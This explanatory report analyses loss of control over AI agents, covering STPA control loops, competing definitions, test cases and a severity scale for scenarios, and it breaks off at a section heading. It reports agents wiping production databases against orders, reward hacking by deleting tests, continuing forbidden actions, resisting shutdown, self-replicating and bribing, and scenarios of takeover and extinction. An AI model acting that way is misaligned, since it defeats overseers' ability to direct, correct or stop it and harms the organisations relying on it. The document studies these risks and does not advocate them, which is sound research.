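# Loss of Control over AI Systems: Definitions, and Capability Thresholds for Autonomous Cyber Operations

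## What it means to control an AI system

People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how lasting and how harmful the condition must be to count as loss of control. The disagreement now matters in practice because of agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether OpenAI had lost control of them depends on what control means and on how much of it a developer can have over a system that works largely by itself. Before anything goes wrong, developers also have to judge whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own and, if it can, what precautions they owe.

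### An agent at work

Suppose a company's invoicing program puts the wrong date on some bills. An engineer tells a coding agent to fix the fault without using the internet. The agent reads the program's files and runs its tests, then edits the code and reruns the tests, perhaps dozens of times, until they all pass. Nobody approves each step. The engineer sets the goal but lets the agent decide most of how to reach it, which makes agents useful but also difficult to supervise.

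The company runs the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems and the internet. If the sandbox works, the agent can't reach them even if it tries. The company also sets permissions, which are rules about what the agent may do. For example, the agent may be allowed to edit the invoicing code but not the tests or the password file. Unless a technical barrier enforces these rules, they depend on the agent's compliance. The company also monitors the agent by recording what it does and checking the record.

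*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a leading AI company might supervise its own coding agents. In this reconstruction, software logs the agents' activity and flags what looks suspicious, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. A person usually has to approve any command that isn't on a permitted list, and usually reviews an agent's code before it is merged into the company's codebase. Carlucci and colleagues do not assume that every developer does all of this, or that every agent runs in a sandbox.

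### The control loop

Safety engineers would call this arrangement a control loop, in which a controller acts on a system, receives feedback about the effect and acts again. This idea underlies STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a related method for finding dangerous situations in advance. Both treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when nothing breaks.

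The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software was meant to switch off the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs triggered the same sensors, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had malfunctioned. The false signal was predictable, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

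In the invoicing example, the engineer is the controller, who sets the goal, monitors the agent, corrects it and can stop it. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, describes any controller as having a process model, which is its beliefs about the system, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses an action given those beliefs. The engineer's commands reach the agent through an actuator, such as the permission settings or a stop button, and information comes back through a sensor, such as the activity log. *Controllable AI* (2026) stresses that a human overseeing an agent can intervene and see a readout, but never sees the system's internal state.

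Each link in the control loop can fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines the links in turn, with a human as the controller and an AI system as part of what the human controls.

- The control algorithm can be wrong or go unused. Managers may know that they ought to shut a system down and hold back because the business depends on it, or they may drop a precaution after a quiet period that was only luck.
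- The process model can be false. The engineer may believe that training taught the agent to write correct code, when it taught something that merely looked the same in tests. Or the engineer may underrate the agent, so that the safeguards suit a weaker one.
- The actuator can fail to deliver a command, or the agent can reject a genuine command as coming from an impostor.
- The agent can receive the command and not comply, because it is pursuing some other goal.
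- The sensor can return information that is late or incomplete, or that the agent has manipulated.

A correct command can also be unsafe if it is badly timed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* lists four kinds of unsafe control action: failing to give a necessary command, giving an unsafe one, giving a correct one too early or too late, and stopping an action too soon or continuing it too long. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult with AI, because an agent can act much faster than the person overseeing it.

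Carlucci and colleagues work through a case of this kind, in which security staff order the company's systems to terminate an agent after it has already produced something harmful. Everyone did their job and the shutdown worked, but the alert may have sat in a queue, or the procedure for authorising a shutdown may have taken too long. This is a realistic risk, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. A late stop hardly matters if the agent put the wrong date on an invoice, because the engineer can undo the change, but it gives no control over an act that nobody can undo.

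Control loops also weaken over time. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and forget to withdraw them, or delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the same few reviewers face a growing volume of code. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all reduce control. A new model can reduce it overnight if the monitoring still fits the old one. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from public descriptions of how companies work and have not confirmed them inside any company. They also found that these documents name someone with authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it, though such a person may exist without the public knowing.

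STPA has limits that matter for AI. Barrett and colleagues leave out interactions between multiple agents, and they regard it as an open question whether the method would apply to systems far more intelligent than people. STPA gives a company a list of ways control could fail, but it doesn't yield a probability or guarantee that the list is complete.

### Control without levers

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals would not come about anyway. Someone who wants the sun to rise, for example, does not control the sunrise. This definition is wider than one based on direct intervention, such as an engineer cutting an agent's network connection. It makes sense to say that a school teacher or a government is in control, although neither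 has a comparable mechanism.

This account keeps the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and adds three other requirements. Whoever is in control must also be able to set goals and change them. They need enough capacity to handle the disturbances they meet, as a heating system that copes with ordinary cold may fail in a blizzard. And their subordinates' goals must fit their own sufficiently well. Intervention can be indirect. A delivery company, for example, controls its trucks by setting routes and offering drivers bonuses, rather than by steering.

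Control is therefore always relative to a person or group and to a level. The company with the invoicing program might lose control of one agent's session but keep control of its software, because reviewers throw away whatever the session produced. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI, which are less able to do their work even though no AI system controls them.

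Under this broad definition, a patient in a coma and a deadlocked parliament have also lost control. That is acceptable in a study of how societies cope with AI, but less helpful for deciding whether a company still controls a particular model. For that, an engineer asks more specific questions, namely whether the staff can see what the model is doing and whether they can stop it in time. The wider definition adds a reminder that somebody has to choose the goal in the first place.

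### Four ways to obey a command

Even a clear goal can be interpreted in different ways. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
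- Under intention-based control it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it does not wait for a command. It drives to the gym, on the calculation that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy calls the third kind "aligned" control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rename it "intention-based" control to avoid confusion with alignment in general.

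An AI that obeys literally can kill the passenger, and one with delegated control leaves the passenger with no say, so Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. A coding agent falls somewhere between the two. If an engineer says only "make the tests pass", a literal agent may delete the test that fails. The engineer therefore wants implicit or intention-based control, and has to let the agent do some of the interpreting. Under Uuk and colleagues' definition, this becomes loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer how the system behaves.

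### Six terms that people confuse

Accounts of AI incidents often run together events that differ in cause and in seriousness. The invoicing example can supply a case of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the invoicing example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses the system to do harm | A dishonest employee has the agent add code that diverts payments |
| Malfunction | The system does not work as its makers designed it to | The agent garbles a file and the program no longer starts |
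| Misalignment | The system pursues an objective that the people responsible did not intend | The agent pursues a clean test report instead of correct invoices |
| Unauthorised action | The system does something outside what the people responsible have permitted | The agent opens the password file |
| Containment failure | An agent reaches systems from which its developers meant to isolate it | The agent gets from its sandbox to the internet |
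| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system | The engineer orders a halt and the agent carries on |

These overlap, but none of them guarantees the rest. The agent can open the password file without leaving its sandbox. If it reaches the internet through a connection that a technician forgot to close, and a colleague notices and cuts the line within a minute, containment has failed but control has held. Control can also fail while containment holds. Carlucci and colleagues speak of loss of control inside a company when staff can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm, and those changes need never leave the company's own computers. In the case of misuse, the dishonest employee may have perfect control of the agent while the employer lacks it, so one has to specify whose control is at stake.

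### Alignment is not the same as control

Alignment concerns the objectives a system pursues, while control concerns what people can do about its behaviour. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary. The agent described earlier, which pursues a clean test report, is engaged in reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. If the sandbox prevents the agent from altering the tests, and a reviewer rejects code that only hides the fault, the engineers can still direct the agent, correct it and switch it off, so it is under control despite being misaligned. How long this lasts depends on the agent's abilities, since safeguards that contain a weak agent may fail against a stronger one. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether any safeguards would contain a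 highly capable agent.

Alignment may not be sufficient for control. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that good behaviour does not guarantee that people can interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a running agent. They gave 900 high-risk tasks to an agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded. In 63% of the tasks, the agent continued on a forbidden course despite an explicit safety or control condition. Two sets of added safeguards lowered that figure only to 58% and 59%. Many of the tasks were derived from prompts designed to trick a model, so the result combines failures to refuse a bad request with failures to obey an order to stop. It therefore does not show how often an agent ignores a plain order in ordinary work, but it is evidence against relying on safety training as a substitute for a working way to stop the agent.

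The two positions can be reconciled, since Uuk and colleagues have a perfectly aligned system in mind and Li and colleagues are testing the models that training actually produces. Barrett and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system understands its controller's aims better than the controller does and declines an order because obeying would cause the harm the controller wants to avoid. The outcome may be good, but the decision no longer rests with the controller. Whether such a system counts as aligned depends on whether the developer also intended it to defer. Users are in a different position from developers, because a model that faithfully follows its developer may refuse a user's request.

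The control loop has a counterpart at the company level. Carlucci and colleagues state that if a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, the developer must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it must have, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt.

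## How reports and codes define loss of control

A developer that promises to prevent loss of control must know what counts as one. Expert panels, regulators and research institutes have written definitions, but an event that is a loss of control under one can be an ordinary accident under another. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) quotes a policy specialist who calls the term "poorly defined to date". It adds that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has technically escaped control, and so has a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources around the world.

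### Control that nobody can regain

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest of the main definitions: control is lost when one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". More than 100 experts, some nominated by governments, contributed to the report, which surveys AI research.

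The 2025 edition had a different second condition, "no clear path to regaining control", which remains in the glossary of the 2026 edition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it was unclear whether this wording covered a system that people could bring back under control, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. The new wording in the main text does cover it. Suppose a system has copied itself into data centres on every continent, and everyone knows that shutting them all down for a week would get rid of it. This case meets the definition in the main text because the shutdown would be ruinous, but arguably fails the one in the glossary because the path to regaining control is clear.

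Bengio and colleagues' definition requires a system to be outside "anyone's" control, so a system that even one person still controls does not meet it. They accept that somebody might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control. Such a system would meet their definition only once that person had also lost or given up control of it.

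The definition sets no minimum level of harm. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios of varying severity, with human extinction as the most severe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts their definition on the ground that it covers only catastrophic and existential cases. The wording does not imply this, because the cost of regaining control is separate from the damage done in the meantime. A harmless program that had spread to a hundred million computers, for example, could be extremely expensive to remove. Other texts make the danger an explicit condition. Stix and colleagues quote a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a 2025 meeting of experts in Shanghai, in which the escaped systems must be "posing catastrophic and existential risks".

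The definition also does not mention resistance, although the chapter around it covers only systems that actively undermine control and excludes the gradual surrender of decisions to AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" but expressly includes such a surrender, so the two documents cover different events even though they share most of a definition.

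### Control that people cannot rely on

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the limited number of providers with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a provider must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

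The Code defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition applies whether or not they can regain control, and the word "reliably" sets a high standard. Stix and colleagues conclude that products already on the market can meet this definition. One of their examples is a model that cheats to get a high score on a test, so its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. Another is a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database (the one its live service depends on) after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither example comes close to meeting the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because control was easy to regain.

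Stix and colleagues reach their conclusion by reading "or" to mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. The wording also allows a narrower reading, on which people lose control only when they have lost all three abilities and can no longer direct the model, modify it or shut it down. "Or" has this meaning when we say that a patient has lost the ability to walk or talk, since the patient can do neither. The owner of the wiped database could still close the program, so that case would not count as loss of control on the narrower reading. The wider reading seems to suit the Code's purpose better, since a provider is supposed to look for the danger before all three abilities are lost.

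The Code also does not specify which humans it means. Uuk and colleagues are more precise, defining loss of control in terms of what developers can predict and steer. Their definition does not require resistance, so a merely erratic system could satisfy it. They nevertheless limit their review of the evidence to systems that seek power, because they consider a system that fights correction much harder to recover from than an unpredictable one. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the Code's definition lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to new goals among the possible sources of the risk, but requires none of them.

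The Code accounts for harm indirectly, by classifying loss of control as a "systemic risk", a term that the AI Act reserves for risks with a significant impact. A provider therefore has no reason to file an assessment every time a chatbot fails to follow an instruction, even if the definition alone might cover such cases.

### Departure from what people intended

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a situation in which a system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse outcomes that are both undesired and unintended. In the slightly different version in the report's introduction, the operator cannot return the *system* to an earlier safe state. The difference matters in practice because restarting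 an agent from a clean copy is usually easy, but the data it erased may be impossible to recover.

Because this definition begins with a breach of authority, it doesn't cover cases where people willingly hand over power. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call that loss of control *to* AI, and contrast it with loss of control *of* AI, in which a system gets past its safeguards. They illustrate both with the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to the party. The political system then came to serve mainly its own survival, in ways that none of its creators fully controlled.

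*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. The legal scholar Li Qiang, who wrote it, therefore builds one from the ordinary meaning of control. Under his definition, a system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Almost any malfunction meets the first condition, including the agent garbling a file in the invoicing example. The second condition is closer to the EU Code's definition, but adds oversight.

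Adding oversight to a definition of loss of control makes it less clear, because a person may be able to watch a system without being able to stop it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises earlier work for failing to distinguish oversight from control. It also objects that the AI Act assumes human oversight will make regulation effective without defining what this requires, and that the Code of Practice does not define it either. If a definition mentions only oversight, control counts as lost whenever nobody is watching the system, even if it behaves perfectly and can be switched off.

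The glossary also quotes a "behavioural" definition from a 2025 Chinese white paper on the safety of AI agents. Under this definition, control is lost when an agent leaves its predefined course and causes "unpredictable physical consequences". This happens because its objective function (the formula that scores its success) does not match what people wanted, because it mismanages resources, or because its behaviour drifts as it evolves. The definition can include failures without a misaligned goal, such as mismanaged resources. Because the consequences must be physical, a delivery robot that swerves into a crowd would qualify, but an agent that corrupts a company's accounts probably would not.

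Other Chinese texts differ again. Tsinghua CISS uses the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as its reference point. The framework describes a sudden leap in intelligence after which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. It also applies the term to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles that extremists might obtain with the help of AI. In that case the knowledge is out of control, and no AI system acts on its own. Bollinger and colleagues would call this malicious use and exclude it. Chinese and Western negotiators could therefore sign a promise to prevent loss of control and have different events in mind.

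### The definitions on five questions

The table goes by the wording of each definition and adds the scope its authors give it where the two differ.

| Definition | Who loses control? | Must recovery be impossible? | Must there be harm? | Must the system resist? | Is one model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues | Everyone | No, extreme cost is enough | No | Not in the definition, but the chapter covers only systems that undermine control | Yes |
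| EU Code of Practice | "Humans", without saying which | No | Not in the definition, but the Code deals with risks of significant impact | No, resistance is one possible cause | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator | The operator must be unable to reverse the outcome or restore the system, but not necessarily for ever | Outcomes must be undesired, but can be of any size | No, but it must exceed its authority | Yes |
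| General Chinese definition, Tsinghua CISS | "Humans", without saying which | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Behavioural" definition in the Chinese white paper | Not stated | No | There must be unpredictable physical consequences | No | Yes |

None of the five definitions requires loss of control to be permanent, although people often assume that it must be. The definitions differ most on who loses control. If an operator lost control of a system that its developer could still switch off remotely, that would count as loss of control under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition but not under Bengio and colleagues' definition.

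The definitions reflect an older disagreement about harm, which Barrett and colleagues describe. Most writers regard loss of control as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, much as a car with failed brakes is dangerous before it hits anything. A minority hold that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself. Neither view requires a definition to include harm as a condition, but on the majority view the definition must describe the state clearly enough for people to recognise it before harm occurs.

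A single system is enough to meet any of the definitions, so the last question hardly separates them, but they differ on whether they also cover several systems. Bengio and colleagues write of "one or more" systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise covers anything from one system to many. The Code's wording is harder to apply if agents from different companies cause trouble together, because each company might truthfully report that it can shut down its own model.

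### Three test cases

An agent at the invoicing company deletes the customer database despite orders to change nothing, and an engineer ends its session a minute later. For Bengio and colleagues, this is not loss of control, because the engineer regained control immediately and at no great cost. Under the Code, it counts as loss of control if failing to direct the agent is enough, but not if the engineer must also have been unable to stop it. The general Chinese definition includes it because the agent did not do what people intended, while the behavioural one probably excludes it because the deletion had no physical consequence.

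Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, whether the staff lost control depends largely on the company's backups. If the company can restore the data, its staff have reversed the outcome. Otherwise, they failed to prevent the deletion and cannot undo it, though they contained the damage and can easily reset the agent. It is debatable whether that is enough to count as keeping control.

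Tsinghua CISS borrows two legal tests from international law that help explain why people's intuitions differ here. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, the company had overall control of its agent throughout, but not effective control of the deletion, because nobody ordered it.

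Real cases can be less clear than the invented one. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution. The service was down for 13 hours. In their view, the system was working as designed. If the agent's permissions allowed the deletion, it may not have exceeded its authority, in which case the incident would not meet the first condition of the Institute for Security and Technology's definition.

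If criminals copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use the model to run frauds, Bengio and colleagues' definition does not apply, because the model does whatever the thieves tell it. Whether the Code's definition applies depends on which humans must be able to control the model. The developer cannot modify the stolen copy or shut it down, but the thieves can do both. If the developer's inability were enough, every company that publishes its weights for download would lose control on the day of release, and few people would describe it that way. The Code does not need a broader definition to cover the crime, because it requires a separate assessment of cyber offence.

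When a model is stolen, the operator in the Institute for Security and Technology's sense is a criminal who is getting the outcomes he wants. Treating the developer as the operator doesn't settle whether control has been lost, because the thieves broke the rules and the model did not. The first alternative in the general Chinese definition has a similar gap, because the model serves objectives intended by humans other than its developers.

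These answers change if the thieves order the model to copy itself and hide from everybody, and then cannot call it back. Nobody then controls the model, and the case meets Bengio and colleagues' definition if removing the copies would be extremely costly, even though criminals caused it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that loss of control can be intentional, for instance when people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

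An electricity company has let an AI system balance its network for ten years. The system works well and obeys every command. It has an off switch, but the managers are afraid to use it because nobody left on the staff can run the network by hand, and they expect a week of blackouts.

If shutting down an obedient system would black out a region, regaining control would be extremely costly, which meets half of Bengio and colleagues' definition. It is harder to argue that an obedient system is outside anyone's control, and their chapter sets aside over-reliance. *The Singapore Consensus* could cover the case if the managers have no clear way to regain control. The managers can still shut the system down, so the case falls outside the Code's definition unless an ability that no sane manager would use does not count. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition excludes the case because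 the system stays within its authority, although the institute would call it a loss of control *to* AI. Under the general Chinese definition, the answer depends on whether an intervention that blacks out a region is still "effective".

The last case shows the risk of relying too much on the word "ability". Having an off switch is little evidence of control if nobody has worked out what happens after someone presses it. A regulator could learn more by asking the electricity company how long it could run without the system and when it last tried to do so.

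### What narrow and broad wordings are good for

Emergency planners have reason to prefer a narrow definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that catastrophic cases need a different response and urgency, and bases its plans on whether control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. These situations call for different plans because people can still work towards recovery in the first but have to live with the result in the second.

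However, the same definition works badly as a trigger for action. In the first hour of an incident, nobody knows whether regaining control will be easy, ruinous or impossible, and the only way to find out may be to try. A team that waited to confirm that the definition was met would start too late. Emergency services respond to a fire alarm first and classify the fire afterwards, and AI developers could likewise respond to an incident before classifying it.

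Early warning requires a broad list of warning signs, defined separately from loss of control itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a distinction from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a kind of behaviour that would point to a coming threat, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They report indications for all seven of their indicators, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, but still describe loss of control as hypothetical. An analyst using this distinction can treat an agent's lie as a serious warning sign without concluding that control has been lost.

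The count of incidents depends heavily on that separation. Bollinger and colleagues describe the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers reviewed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Yet Bollinger and colleagues, writing in June 2026, also state that nobody had confirmed a real-world incident of loss of control. These statements are compatible because the Observatory counts behaviour that might precede a loss of control. Readers who take the project's name literally could mistake the 698 incidents for actual losses of control.

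The EU Code's broad definition of loss of control is easier to defend when it is used for a duty to assess risks in advance. An overly broad definition may make a company examine a danger that turns out to be small, but an overly narrow one could let it decline to examine anything until its model was close to escaping. The same breadth would be harder to justify in a rule that forced a company to shut down its service.

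Vague definitions of loss of control and very strict ones both harm public debate. Stix and colleagues fear that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over minor events, until the public dismisses loss of control as remote and speculative. Under a very strict definition, a company could truthfully deny any loss of control after repeated alarming incidents, as long as somebody eventually regained control. Other industries don't reserve the term for disasters. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can simply mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, which a pilot may well be able to correct.

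Some apparent disagreements about the likelihood of loss of control may also be disagreements about what the term means. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider their scenarios implausible while others think extinction possible, and they attribute the split to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Those differences are real, but someone who doubts that loss of control is likely under the first definition can still accept that it already happens under the second, since nobody disputes that agents sometimes delete databases. After an incident, a developer would tell the public more by stating who was unable to stop what, and for how long, than by confirming or denying that it had lost control.

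## Degrees of loss of control

Each of those definitions is binary: an event either counts as loss of control or it doesn't. Bollinger and colleagues trace this binary view to the early literature on AI safety, in which a sufficiently capable system either stayed under human control or escaped it and threatened humanity's existence. They prefer a more recent view, in which loss of control can be more or less severe and can happen suddenly or build up over years. They also regard control as a property of the whole setting in which a model operates, so the same model could be well under control in one company and barely so in another.

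### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues proposed a graded scale in November 2025. Because existing definitions conflicted, they looked for common features in the disasters that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters.

- The work had to contain a scenario, meaning a passage that explains how an outcome comes about, either as a detailed story or as a detailed argument.
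- The scenario had to fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU Code and the *International AI Safety Report*. Most of the works never use the term, so the reviewers had to judge this for themselves. Forty scenarios passed.
- The scenario had to describe its outcome concretely enough for the reviewers to estimate what it would cost. Twelve passed.

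They placed these twelve on two axes. Severity is how many people an event harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which can require stopping both the AI system and whatever it has already set off. If a system has released a virus, for example, switching the system off does not end the epidemic. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards. Stix and colleagues compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting it means stopping the cascade partway, not standing the fallen ones back up.

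They used economic loss to measure both. An event that harms more people, or harms them more severely, usually causes a larger loss. A harm that takes longer to interrupt usually costs more too, and they cite research on blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises to support this.

### The three bands

Two boundaries divide the scale into three bands. The lower boundary is a loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 assessment of the greatest threats to the United States, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The assessment set the minimum loss for an event of national importance at $100 million for an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation. Their upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term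 potential. They found no dollar figure for this in the literature, so they drew that boundary only as an illustration.

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's shopping agent Operator once bought a user some eggs without asking, when the user had only told it to find the cheapest.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
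- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest possible severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction.

The graph's logarithmic scale runs from 0 (a $1 loss) to 100 (a $550 trillion loss). Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about seven points, which puts the $1.4 billion boundary at 62. The positions in the table follow from the formula and cost estimates that Stix and colleagues published.

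| Scenario | Estimated cost | Position on both axes | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its code | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant slowly makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems that manage electricity grids cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
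| A military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts a regional conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists to release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People can shut down a web of automated production only at the price of decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
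| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The estimates are rough. For the theft, the reviewers took "billions of dollars" to mean three billion. For the security system, they calculated what Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States, which gave a range of $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For the lethal virus, they assumed that between 25% and 35% of the world's population would die and valued each life at $50,000. The "Bounded" band therefore includes an event that kills at least two billion people, which readers can easily forget when they see the word without the graph.

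None of the twelve scenarios falls in the Deviation band. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not have minor mishaps in mind when they discuss loss of control, so they reserve the term for the Bounded and Strict bands. But people who write scenarios about advanced AI choose disasters because disasters worry them, and nobody publishes a threat scenario about a minor mishap, which weakens the inference. Half of the twelve also come from two works, one by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell and the other by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux.

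### One price on two axes

Stix and colleagues describe their taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary for policymakers. Small changes in assumptions can move a scenario from one band to another. The cost estimate for the email assistant is based on a rise of one percentage point in anxiety disorders among American adults. If the rise were only a fifth of a point, the cost would be about $1.3 billion a year and the scenario would count as a Deviation.

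A more serious limitation is that each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes. All twelve points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph cannot show whether severity and persistence ever differ. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for these scenarios. That is doubtful even for the email assistant, which does mild harm to each person but goes unnoticed for years.

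Other events would be even harder to place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. None of the three bands describes an event that is very persistent but only moderately severe. The opposite case is a disaster that costs $10 billion in an hour before engineers easily stop it. Its cost puts it in the Bounded band, but that band's description requires an event to be difficult to contain. Uuk and colleagues summarise Bounded loss of control as high severity with low persistence, which would include the one-hour disaster. Because their summary differs from the original wording, anyone who uses these labels needs to say which version they mean.

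Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to price. They assumed the United States when a scenario had no stated country, and they did not estimate how likely any scenario was. They left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens, because they considered it too uncertain for their method.

### Resistance and surrender

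The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions and cannot check them because the system decides too fast or in ways too complex to follow. Sometimes they can still check but stop doing so because they trust the system. Psychologists have documented many cases of this complacency, which they call automation bias. Competition makes passive loss of control worse, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival.

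The electricity company whose managers are afraid to switch off its system is a case of passive loss, if it is a loss of control at all. Whether a loss is active or passive does not indicate its degree. A chatbot that tries to prevent a user from closing it is actively resisting, but the consequences are trivial. The electricity company's system obeys every order, yet a region could lose power if it failed.

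Researchers have studied active loss of control far more than passive loss. Bengio and colleagues leave passive loss out of their chapter, and Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their review. *The Oversight Game* (2025), one of the exceptions, models the relationship between an agent and its human overseer as a game. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts it or checks. In a demonstration, the two found a way to complete the task without any safety violations. This approach could help when an agent makes too many decisions for a person to review, but it is less likely to help a company that has stopped reviewing decisions because its competitors have.

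### Loss without an event

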